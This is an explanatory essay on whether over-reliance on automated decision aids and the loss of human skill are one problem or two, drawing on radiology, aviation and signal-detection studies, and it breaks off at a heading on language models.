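# Over-reliance on decision-support systems and the loss of human skill: one cause or two?

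## What automation bias and deskilling are

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Deskilling is a decline in a person's ability to do a task without an aid after a period of using one. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in hospitals. Worries about deskilling are older and began with factory work. Writers on medicine and artificial intelligence now often mention the two together, so a reader could easily take them for a single condition with two symptoms.

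Suppose a radiologist reads screening mammograms with software that labels each one "clear" or "suspicious". One morning the software labels a mammogram "clear" although it shows a small cancer. She would have found that cancer on her own, but she sees the label, gives the image a quick look and sends the patient home. Two years later a server fault takes the software down for a day. She reads that day's images alone, as carefully as she can, and misses cancers of a kind she used to catch. The first error is an example of automation bias, because she had the skill to find the cancer but didn't use it, while the later errors are examples of deskilling, because her skill had declined.

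In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. With only ten readers and a test set deliberately stocked with errors, the study is a poor guide to the size of the drop in a real clinic. But lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the same people did much better on the same images without the AI. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, of colonoscopy.

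### Relying on an aid too much

The radiologist's software is a decision-support system, which gives a person a warning, diagnosis, recommendation or draft but formally leaves the decision to that person. Cockpit alarms and chatbots that draft clinical notes are also decision-support systems. An autopilot also carries out the action. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task the machine does, from supplying information to carrying out the action.

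A person who follows an aid's wrong advice makes a commission error. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, provoked such errors with a sham AI. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI, then reread them in later sessions, at least a month apart, with a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label that the researchers had chosen. Four of the X-rays showed lung cancer but were labelled "Normal". Without AI, the radiologists failed to request a follow-up scan for these in an estimated 2.7% of readings. With the false label, they failed to do so in 20.7% to 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the label. The rise was statistically significant for every presentation, but the exact percentages are imprecise because the analysis included only five radiologists, and so only twenty readings of these four X-rays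 per condition.

An omission error is a problem that a person misses because the aid did not flag it. Readers in the eye-tracking study made this error when they missed cancers that the AI had not marked. Whether an error counts as one of omission can depend on screen design. A "Normal" label is advice and an unmarked image is not, but a hurried reader may treat them the same way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, concluded that a "clean" AI read may be the riskiest case for missed cancers, and noted that the readers had coped well with false alarms. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, however, wrong "Abnormal" labels raised needless follow-up requests from 51.4% to more than 80%. Which type of error is more dangerous probably depends on the task and the display.

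Complacency means checking an automated process less than its real failure rate warrants. It can be present when nothing goes wrong, whereas automation bias appears only when the aid is wrong or silent. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. The radiologist's quick look at the mislabelled mammogram could be an example of either.

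Over-reliance, the umbrella term for automation bias and complacency, means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Usage varies, however. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, which gives the narrower term the broader meaning. Because over-reliance depends on the aid's accuracy, how often a person agrees with the aid cannot alone show whether they rely on it too much.

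### Losing a skill, and never having had it

Deskilling is a decline over time in a person's unaided performance, meaning their performance on comparable cases with the aid switched off. Published definitions often include more than this decline. Warm (2025), in *Deskilling and Automation Bias*, a post for teachers of health professionals, defines deskilling as an erosion of judgement, competence or reasoning "due to over-reliance on automated systems", which assumes that over-reliance is the cause. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, a qualitative study, adopts a definition of deskilling as reduced opportunity to exercise a skill. Reduced opportunity may well lead to reduced ability, but some people might keep their ability with very little practice. To find out whether over-reliance or lack of practice causes deskilling, researchers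 need a definition that includes neither.

Medical writers distinguish two further risks. Never-skilling occurs when a person fails to acquire a skill because they used an aid when they should have been learning. Mis-skilling occurs when a person learns the aid's errors. Berzin and Topol (2025) set out both terms alongside deskilling in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, a short Lancet article. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) use "upskilling inhibition" for something close to never-skilling, in which trainees who always receive a solution miss the chance to learn by working through hard cases under supervision.

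A mis-skilled reader and a deskilled reader may score equally badly with the aid off, but the mis-skilled reader should repeat the particular errors that the aid makes. Mis-skilling also has a tie to automation bias that deskilling lacks. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on dental training, describes mis-skilling as flawed reasoning that people pick up by uncritically accepting incorrect output. On that account, people must make commission errors to become mis-skilled, whereas deskilling could in principle follow from years of advice that was always right.

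Economists and sociologists were already using "deskilling" in a different sense, to mean a fall in the skill a job requires. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers use machinery to break skilled work into simple pieces that cheaper workers can do. A machinist whose employer installs an automatic lathe and hires an unskilled operator to mind it can still cut metal as well as before. Conversely, a hospital may require the same qualifications of its radiologists after ten years of AI, even though the radiologists themselves have become worse at reading scans. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives both senses in consecutive sentences, first a fall in the skill that a task requires and then an erosion of clinicians' own reasoning. Only the second sense, a change in the person, can sensibly be compared with automation bias.

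### The two effects compared

| | Automation bias | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|
| What an observer sees | The person follows wrong advice, or misses a problem that the aid did not flag | The person does worse than before on comparable cases |
| Is the aid present? | Yes | No; the loss shows when the aid is off |
| How soon can it appear? | At the first wrong or missing output | Only after a period of aided work |
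| Can anyone reverse it at once? | In principle, by checking the case or switching off the aid | No; the person has to practise again |
| What has changed? | How the person handles this decision | The person's ability |

A person who has lost a skill still lacks it when using a decision aid, but good results hide the loss as long as the aid works. The person may not notice it either. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites a warning from Joyner and colleagues that AI assistants may impair people's cognitive skills in ways those people cannot detect.

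It is harder to establish whether a loss of skill is reversible. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, notes that an aid can change how people approach a task, and that the changed approach may persist when the aid is gone. A clinician used to stepwise prompts may go on reasoning one step at a time instead of planning ahead. They would do badly on the first day without the aid, but the cause might be a habit that fades within a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks written for policymakers, lists the difficulty of telling short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting shift as an open problem. One bad day during a server fault therefore does not establish deskilling. The radiologist in the example would have to keep reading worse after she had got used to working alone again.

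### Three hard cases

Suppose a clerk working alone codes 80 of 100 insurance claims correctly, and a decision aid codes 95 correctly. If the clerk accepts every suggestion, five claims will be wrong. Now suppose the clerk overrides ten suggestions without knowing where the aid tends to fail. On average, the clerk gets eight of those claims right and the aid would have got 9.5, so overriding adds 1.5 errors. Accepting every suggestion is the better policy. The five errors that remain under that policy are commission errors by definition, but they are not over-reliance, because the clerk relied on the aid no more than its accuracy warranted.

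The verdict changes if the claim form plainly contradicts the suggestion and the clerk has stopped reading the form. The two clerks look alike from the outside. Similarly, Sánchez points out that doctors who almost never override an AI may be accepting its output uncritically, but their low override rate may equally reflect an accurate model, simple cases, a well-set alert threshold or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree.

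Suppose the clerk, working alone, got 90 claims right before the aid arrived but now gets only 80. The aid was always better than the clerk, so relying on it was sensible, but the clerk still lost skill. If that can happen, a person can become deskilled without ever over-relying.

A pilot can be deskilled without being over-reliant, the opposite of the clerk who no longer reads the form. Years of autopilot may leave a pilot clumsy at flying by hand, but one who still compares every automated output with the instruments would catch a fault quickly. Aviation regulators seem to regard maintaining skill and checking automation as separate duties. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to maintain their manual flying skills and also to perform continuous reasonableness checks on what the automation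 produces. The pilot's case shows deskilling alone only if checking and flying draw on different abilities. A pilot who no longer has a feel for a normal descent may also be slower to notice an abnormal one.

A novice who reads scans badly with the aid off, and always did, has not been deskilled, because no skill has declined. Whether this is never-skilling depends on what the novice would have learned without the aid, which a before-and-after comparison of one person cannot show. Vaishya and Vaish describe a surgical resident whose software classifies a fracture and recommends the fixation before the resident has thought about either. Such a resident may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. Following the aid may even be the novice's best choice for the current patient, for the same arithmetical reason as with the clerk. The term "automation bias" does not fit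 the novice well, since the novice has little independent judgement for the advice to replace.

### How current writing joins them

Much recent writing groups the two effects together. Warm calls them "closely intertwined threats". Computer Weekly summarised the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as warning that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory while also encouraging automation bias. Vaishya and Vaish treat automation bias as evidence of deskilling. They cite radiology and pathology studies in which incorrect AI prompts reversed correct diagnoses, along with the colonoscopy result, and find the pattern consistent with skill atrophy. The prompt studies do not support that interpretation. The radiologists who accepted a false "Normal" had almost always read the same X-rays correctly in an earlier session, and nothing in the experiment suggests that their ability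 had since declined.

The literature relates automation bias and deskilling in three different ways. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, trace automation bias, deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling to a single source, the offloading of complex mental work onto AI. Greengrass also groups them, using the term "design inversion" for support that worsens the weakness it was meant to relieve, acutely through over-reliance and cumulatively through loss of independent ability. The eye-care study describes over-reliance as a precursor to deskilling. Two other works treat them separately. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European transplant society, describe automation bias and then say that deskilling arises "in parallel",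 while Sánchez reviews the evidence on each as a separate mechanism. None of these works tests the relation it describes.

The right remedy for a hospital depends on which claim is true. If off-loading causes both effects, reducing it should help with both. If over-reliance erodes skill, reducing over-reliance should also protect skill. If the effects are separate, a remedy for one will leave the other in place. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that a sham AI had wrongly labelled "Normal" when it drew a box around suspicious regions (20.7%, against 33.0% without boxes). But the boxes don't keep radiologists in practice at working without the AI. Vaishya and Vaish recommend that trainee surgeons have regular sessions with the AI switched off. These sessions might maintain skill but leave the surgeons just as ready to accept a wrong recommendation.

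## What a common cause would mean, and how to test for it

People who call automation bias and deskilling one problem could mean at least four things. Some upstream condition might cause both. Automation bias might cause deskilling, or deskilling might cause automation bias. Or researchers might have given two names to a single state. Any of these would explain why the effects turn up in the same workplaces, so they are easy to confuse. But they imply different results when an employer changes the upstream condition or treats only one of the effects, and different patterns over time.

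### Four versions of "one problem"

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes both automation bias and skill atrophy to a change in workers' role. As workers hand more complex tasks to AI agents, they turn from active participants into passive overseers. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) instead traces both effects to people trusting the technology too much.

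Both effects require an aid, so the aid itself is trivially a common cause. A common cause worth testing for must vary among people who all have the aid, such as how passive their role is. If a passive role causes both effects, a hospital that makes its radiologists' role more active while keeping the software should see less over-reliance and less skill loss. Over-reliance might drop within days, while lost skill would return only with practice. Treating just one of the effects should not reduce the other. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the point with a barometer. A fall in air pressure moves the dial and also brings on a storm, but moving the dial by hand has no effect on the weather.

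*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, instead attributes skill loss to over-reliance, through "the repeated exercise of automation bias". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging active reasoning and verification. If so, people who learn to rely less on the aid should keep their skill, and those who over-rely most should later lose the most skill. Extra practice would preserve people's skill but would not make them defer to the aid any less.

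*AI as Teammate* adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, and that the damage comes as these acts accumulate. But the insurance clerk who rightly accepts a better aid's suggestions is not over-relying, and gets no more practice than a clerk who accepts them blindly. A fair test would compare people who use the aid equally often but differ in how well they judge when to trust it. If both groups lose skill at the same rate, the cause is use of the aid rather than over-reliance.

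The causation could also run the other way, from lost skill to over-reliance. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes a vicious cycle in which people lose the skill to take over when the technology fails, and so come to depend on it even more. If so, practice should reduce over-reliance, and skill should fall before over-reliance grows. But lost skill can't fully explain automation bias, since the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment accepted false labels from a sham AI they had only just begun to use. Growing dependence alone also wouldn't show growing over-reliance, because someone who has become much worse than the aid has good reason to follow it more often. Researchers would have to show that reliance grew by more than the loss of skill justified.

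The idea that over-reliance and deskilling are a single state is mostly implicit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists both alongside "cognitive dependence", "cognitive debt" and "cognitive surrender", but doesn't settle how many distinct conditions these terms cover. Doctors face a similar difficulty with patients who have several diagnoses at once. *Defining Comorbidity* (Valderas, Starfield and colleagues, 2009) points out that when loosely defined conditions occur together, the classification itself may be at fault. Some would argue, for example, that depression and anxiety belong to one spectrum. If over-reliance and deskilling were one state, nobody could change one without changing the other, so a single well-established case of one changing alone would refute the idea.

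| If this is true | Changing the upstream condition | Treating only one effect | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition causes both | Both effects change | The other effect stays | Neither has to come first, though skill loss takes longer to show |
| Over-reliance causes skill loss | Skill improves only if over-reliance falls | Less over-reliance protects skill; practice alone leaves over-reliance in place | Over-reliance comes first |
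| Skill loss causes over-reliance | Over-reliance falls only if skill improves | Practice reduces over-reliance; less over-reliance does not restore skill | Skill loss comes first |
| They are one state | Both change together | Nobody can do this | Both appear and fade together |
| They are separate | A condition that matters to one may not matter to the other | The other effect stays | No fixed order |

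No single experiment can separate all the explanations. If a remedy fixes over-reliance but leaves skill loss unchanged, the two could still have a common cause, or they could be separate effects. If giving people a more active role improved both, that could also reflect a common cause, or the role could affect over-reliance, which in turn affects skill. To rule out that chain, researchers would have to reduce over-reliance without changing the role and see whether skill improves.

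The test also requires a change that can affect the outcome only through the thing the experimenter set out to change, which *Causation and Manipulability* calls a "surgical" change. Suppose a hospital makes radiologists record their own reading before the AI label appears. They may defer less, but they also get daily practice. If their skill then holds up, nobody can tell whether the reduced deference or the practice preserved it.

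### Why co-occurrence is not enough

*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, defines two events, A and B, as correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, or p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that such a correlation means that A causes B, that B causes A, or that something else causes both. The correlation alone does not show which of the three is true.

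Reichenbach added a condition that a common cause has to meet. In his example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. The correlation disappears if we look only at nights with tainted food, or only at nights without it. Likewise, if a passive role causes both over-reliance and skill loss, then among radiologists whose roles are equally passive, the deskilled ones should over-rely no more often than the rest. That result would not prove a common cause, because the statistics would look the same if over-reliance made people passive and passivity then eroded their skill.

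Some correlations have no causal link behind them. Valderas and colleagues discuss selection bias as one source. Diseases cluster more in patients who seek care than in the general population, as the statistician Berkson observed decades ago. Accident reports could mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 10% of pilots check the autopilot too little, 10% are clumsy at flying by hand, and the two problems are unrelated. Suppose also that an autopilot fault leads to a crash only when the pilot has both problems, since a careful checker catches the fault and a good flyer recovers from it. Only 1% of pilots would have both problems, but every report of a crash caused by an autopilot fault would describe one of those pilots.

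Two things can also be correlated just because both rise over time. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, as the philosopher Elliott Sober noted, and there is no reason to think they are connected. If over-reliance and skill loss both rise at a hospital over ten years, that may be the same kind of coincidence. A definition like Warm's, which makes over-reliance part of deskilling, also guarantees a correlation between the two, whatever the facts are.

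Surveys of AI users have a more basic weakness, because most compare different people at a single point in time. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the studies link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking but do not establish a decline in skill. In one survey it covers, Chinese university students who reported greater dependence on AI also reported weaker critical thinking, but their critical thinking may have been weaker before they used AI.

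### Measuring skill with the aid off

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of skill that over-reliance cannot distort and a measure of over-reliance that accounts for skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a way to get both from the same set of tests. Most of the paper models why organisations let skill lapse, but the measurement protocol does not depend on that model.

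Reviewers look for a specified kind of error in new cases, some of which contain one and some of which are clean. Researchers can plant the errors if natural ones are too rare. The reviewers work through some cases with the aid and others without it, and the researchers score the aid by itself too. Each test yields a hit rate, the share of errors caught, and a false-alarm rate, the share of clean cases wrongly flagged. A standard index of sensitivity from signal detection theory combines them:

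d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and flags 5% of clean cases has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Guessing gives a d' of 0.

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, people who catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms would catch 79% if they accepted 20% false alarms, with the same d'. So if a clinic's detection rate falls from 79% to 50%, its staff may simply have become more reluctant to raise an alarm. If their unaided d' falls on comparable cases, they have become worse at telling errors from clean cases.

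### Why the squares add

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer a noisy impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of clean cases form one bell curve, and those of cases with errors form another, higher on the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d'.

Suppose two sources of evidence each have a d' of 1, and their noise is independent. If someone adds their scores, the distance between the centres doubles to 2. The standard deviation of the noise rises only from 1 to the square root of 2, or about 1.41, because a chance high score from one source is often offset by a chance low score from the other. The combined d' is 2 divided by 1.41, which is also about 1.41. Its square is 2, the sum of the two original squares.

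When one source is better than the other, the best method is to weight each score by its own d'. The distance between the centres is then the sum of the two squares, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation leaves the square root of the sum, so the squares add again:

best possible aided d'² = person's unaided d'² + aid's own d'²

Researchers can then compare this ideal with the d'² that the person achieves with the aid. The achieved d'² falls short of the sum if the person defers to the aid, because they then ignore their own evidence. It also falls short if the person's evidence overlaps with the aid's, because the sum then counts the shared part twice. Gan and Gan interpret the size of the shortfall as the combined effect of deference and overlap.

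### Two reviewers

The table below compares two hypothetical reviewers, using Gan and Gan's formula and some of the figures from their example. Both reviewers use an aid that gives each case a graded suspicion score and has a d'² of 6.25, and both flag 5% of clean cases. Reviewer A is skilled but copies the aid. Reviewer B has almost no skill, with the d'² of 0.25 that Gan and Gan assume for people without task-specific training, but combines their own evidence perfectly with the aid's.

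| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided d'² | 2.71 | 0.25 |
| Best possible aided d'² | 8.96 | 6.50 |
| Actual aided d'² | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Shortfall | 2.71 | 0 |
| Errors caught without the aid | 50% | 13% |
| Errors caught with the aid | 80% | 82% |
| Errors caught with full use of all evidence | 91% | 82% |

On an ordinary day, a supervisor would see almost no difference between A and B, and might slightly prefer B. When the aid goes down, A catches half of the errors and B about one in eight. A over-relies on the aid, since using the evidence in front of them would raise detection from 80% to 91%. But copying the aid still catches far more errors than A would catch alone, so the supervisor may well be very satisfied with it. B relies on the aid almost as heavily, and is right to, because B has so little to add.

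B could be a deskilled expert or a beginner, and only an earlier score would show which.

Measures that leave out unaided skill cannot tell the two apart. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a "dependency ratio", which divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and the AI together. If performance is measured as the share of errors caught, the ratio is 1.00 for A and 0.98 for B, and the paper's guidelines would put both in or at the edge of the "AI-dominated" range. The paper also proposes regular tests with the AI off, which would show whether B's unaided performance had declined. It groups high dependence and falling skill together as "cognitive delegation", but describing it takes two separate numbers, so one might change without the other.

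### Reading the shortfall

A shortfall can also come from deferring too little. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments in which 113 people in total judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. A simulated aid, correct 93% of the time, gave its judgement before each image. The aid's d' was 3, and participants' aided d' averaged about 1 below the ideal in every experiment. Overlap between the aid's errors and the participants' cannot explain this shortfall, because the aid erred at random, regardless of how an image looked.

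Deference alone cannot explain the results either. Participants' average score with the aid was lower than the aid's own in all three experiments, although in one the difference could have been chance. They would probably have done better by copying the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, attributes similar losses to disuse, or giving the aid too little weight. The losses were largest when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people working with an aid fell far short of the ideal.

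So researchers have to find out how a shortfall arose. If a person using the aid scores lower than the aid does alone, that suggests underuse, since someone who copies the aid will match its score. Otherwise, researchers can look at the cases the aid got wrong. Reviewer A would repeat the aid's errors, whereas a person who mostly ignored the aid would make different ones.

Another problem with the raw shortfall is that deference can't make it larger than the person's own unaided d'². Suppose reviewer A's unaided d'² falls from 2.71 to 0.25 while A keeps copying the aid. The shortfall also falls from 2.71 to 0.25, as if A had almost stopped deferring. Someone using it to test whether skill loss causes over-reliance could easily conclude that skill loss reduces over-reliance. A safer measure is the share of their own evidence that people still use, which is the aided d'² minus the aid's d'²,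 divided by the unaided d'². For A, this share is zero at both dates. When a person has hardly any skill left, though, the share becomes too unstable to be much use.

### Assumptions and test sizes

The method assumes that the person's evidence and the aid's are independent, which may well be false for real aids. If a radiologist and an AI both struggle with dense breast tissue, their combined evidence is worth less than the sum of the two, even if the radiologist uses all of it. But some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so the aided score may exceed the sum and some deference may go undetected.

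The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can check this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds, where equal widths give a straight line with a slope of one. If the slope is not one, Gan and Gan recommend an index that allows for unequal widths. Many aids also report only "clear" or "suspicious", which discards information that a graded score would keep, so the display may cause part of the shortfall.

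The tests also have to be large. With 100 cases that contain errors and 100 clean ones, Gan and Gan put the standard error of an unaided d'² of 2.71 at about 0.8. That is precise enough to tell reviewer A from reviewer B, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that one period without practice or training would cause in their example. By the same approximation, it would take about 3,600 cases of each kind at each date for a loss that small to be twice its standard error. Researchers can test each person on fewer cases by pooling many reviewers or waiting longer between tests.

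The shortfall is noisier still, because it combines three scores. For reviewer A, three separate tests of 100 and 100 cases would give a standard error of about 2.0 on a shortfall of 2.71. Scoring the aid on the same cases that A reviewed with it reduces the standard error to about 0.8, because A and the aid then make identical errors and the noise in their scores cancels.

To see which effect comes first, researchers would have to repeat the tests over months or years. Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to teams in random order, so that at any time some teams have used it longer than others. They would separately assign some teams at random to extra training. The staggered start would help distinguish the tool's effect from other changes over the same period, such as harder cases or new staff. The randomly assigned training would show whether replacing lost practice prevents the decline.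 If the researchers also measured the shortfall at each test, they could see whether the teams that kept their skill became less deferential.

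## Evidence that people over-rely on automated advice

Most experiments on over-reliance are simpler than the protocol Gan and Gan propose. Participants work with an aid that is usually right, but the researchers make it fail on a few chosen cases. They then compare the participants' errors on those cases with the errors of people who had no aid, because people also miss things when they work alone. Many recent studies leave out the unaided group, which makes their results harder to interpret.

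### The simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. For half of them, the aid announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

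Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
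| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the other averages.)

Using the aid, the students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. The aided group did better overall, so giving them the aid was a good decision, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the errors as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The students would have done even better if they had used the aid's announcements and also kept watching the gauges.

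The joystick task doesn't seem to have kept the aided students from watching the gauges, since the unaided students did both. The aided students were no better with the joystick, found the experiment just as difficult, and reported just as much effort. If the aid freed some of their attention, it is unclear what they used it for.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). These correlations don't establish a cause, but they suggest that people can stop checking an aid without believing that it is always right.

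Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, while only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist.

### How attention moves away from the automated task

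Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers one explanation for complacency and automation bias. It begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to watch a particular system less closely. This tendency is stronger when the system does more of the task and has been highly and consistently reliable. It also varies with people's attitudes to technology and their confidence in their own ability.

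Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose a pilot steers by hand while an automated system monitors the engines. When steering becomes difficult, the pilot has to neglect something else, and the engines seem the safest to neglect. The pilot may look at the engine gauges less often, or may look without taking in the reading, as some people did in a later process-control experiment. Either way, the pilot loses track of the engines' condition. This does no harm while the automation works. But if the automation misses a fault, the pilot will probably miss it too, and if it gives a wrong instruction, the pilot will have little to check it against.

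Each time a pilot skips checks and the flight is uneventful, the checks seem less necessary, so the pilot trusts the automation more and pays even less attention. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but reliable systems rarely fail, so most of a pilot's experience encourages less checking. In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

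Research on complacency had mostly examined how people monitor automated processes, while research on automation bias examined how they make decisions with automated advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both cases people trust the automation too much and pay too little attention to information that could reveal an error. Practice does not cure complacency, and they found that neither instructions nor teamwork prevented automation bias.

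A second experiment by Skitka had mostly similar results. It used the same flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Training students to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the usual training, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because people can remember to question an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm is missing.

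The model does not explain every case. Overtrust can't fully explain the behavior of the students in the first experiment, who thought the aid was worse than it was. Automation bias can also occur without competition from other tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found it in medical tasks that people performed one at a time, such as reading scans.

The model also covers only over-reliance. The pilot in the example loses track of what the engines are doing, but can catch up by checking the gauges. The model does not describe any loss of skill in flying or in diagnosing engine faults. It therefore gives complacency and automation bias a common explanation, but does not explain deskilling.

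### Doctors who change a right answer

In medicine, researchers often ask doctors to decide on a case, show them advice and then let them change their answer. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2014) reports a study of this kind with 26 British general practitioners and 20 prescribing scenarios. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. As in the flight experiment, the advice corrected more errors than it caused.

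*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they were misled, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they were misled.

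The medical rates of 5% and 7% are not directly comparable with the 41% of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed, because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right or the doctor was already wrong. Suppose that only 140 of the 560 pathology assessments combined a right first answer with wrong advice. The 38 harmful changes would then be 27% of the cases in which such a change was possible. These studies might also underestimate over-reliance on advice that appears together with the case, because committing to an answer first may make people more willing to defend it.

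### Does experience protect people?

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were. They saw each mammogram together with a suggested rating from a sham AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating much less often when the suggestion was wrong.

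*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same brain scans, false AI finding |
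|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the difference between them combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. Readers without advice might have scored somewhere in between. The aneurysm study does have an unaided comparison, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. In both studies, experience seems to help people resist wrong advice, though the size of the effect differs.

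Experience may help less when the aid fails to flag a problem. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study were experienced too, and they did much worse with the AI than without it on cancers it had not marked. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible explanation is that an expert can recognise a harmless blood vessel that the aid has marked, but has to search for a cancer that it has not marked.

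### Wrong advice from language models

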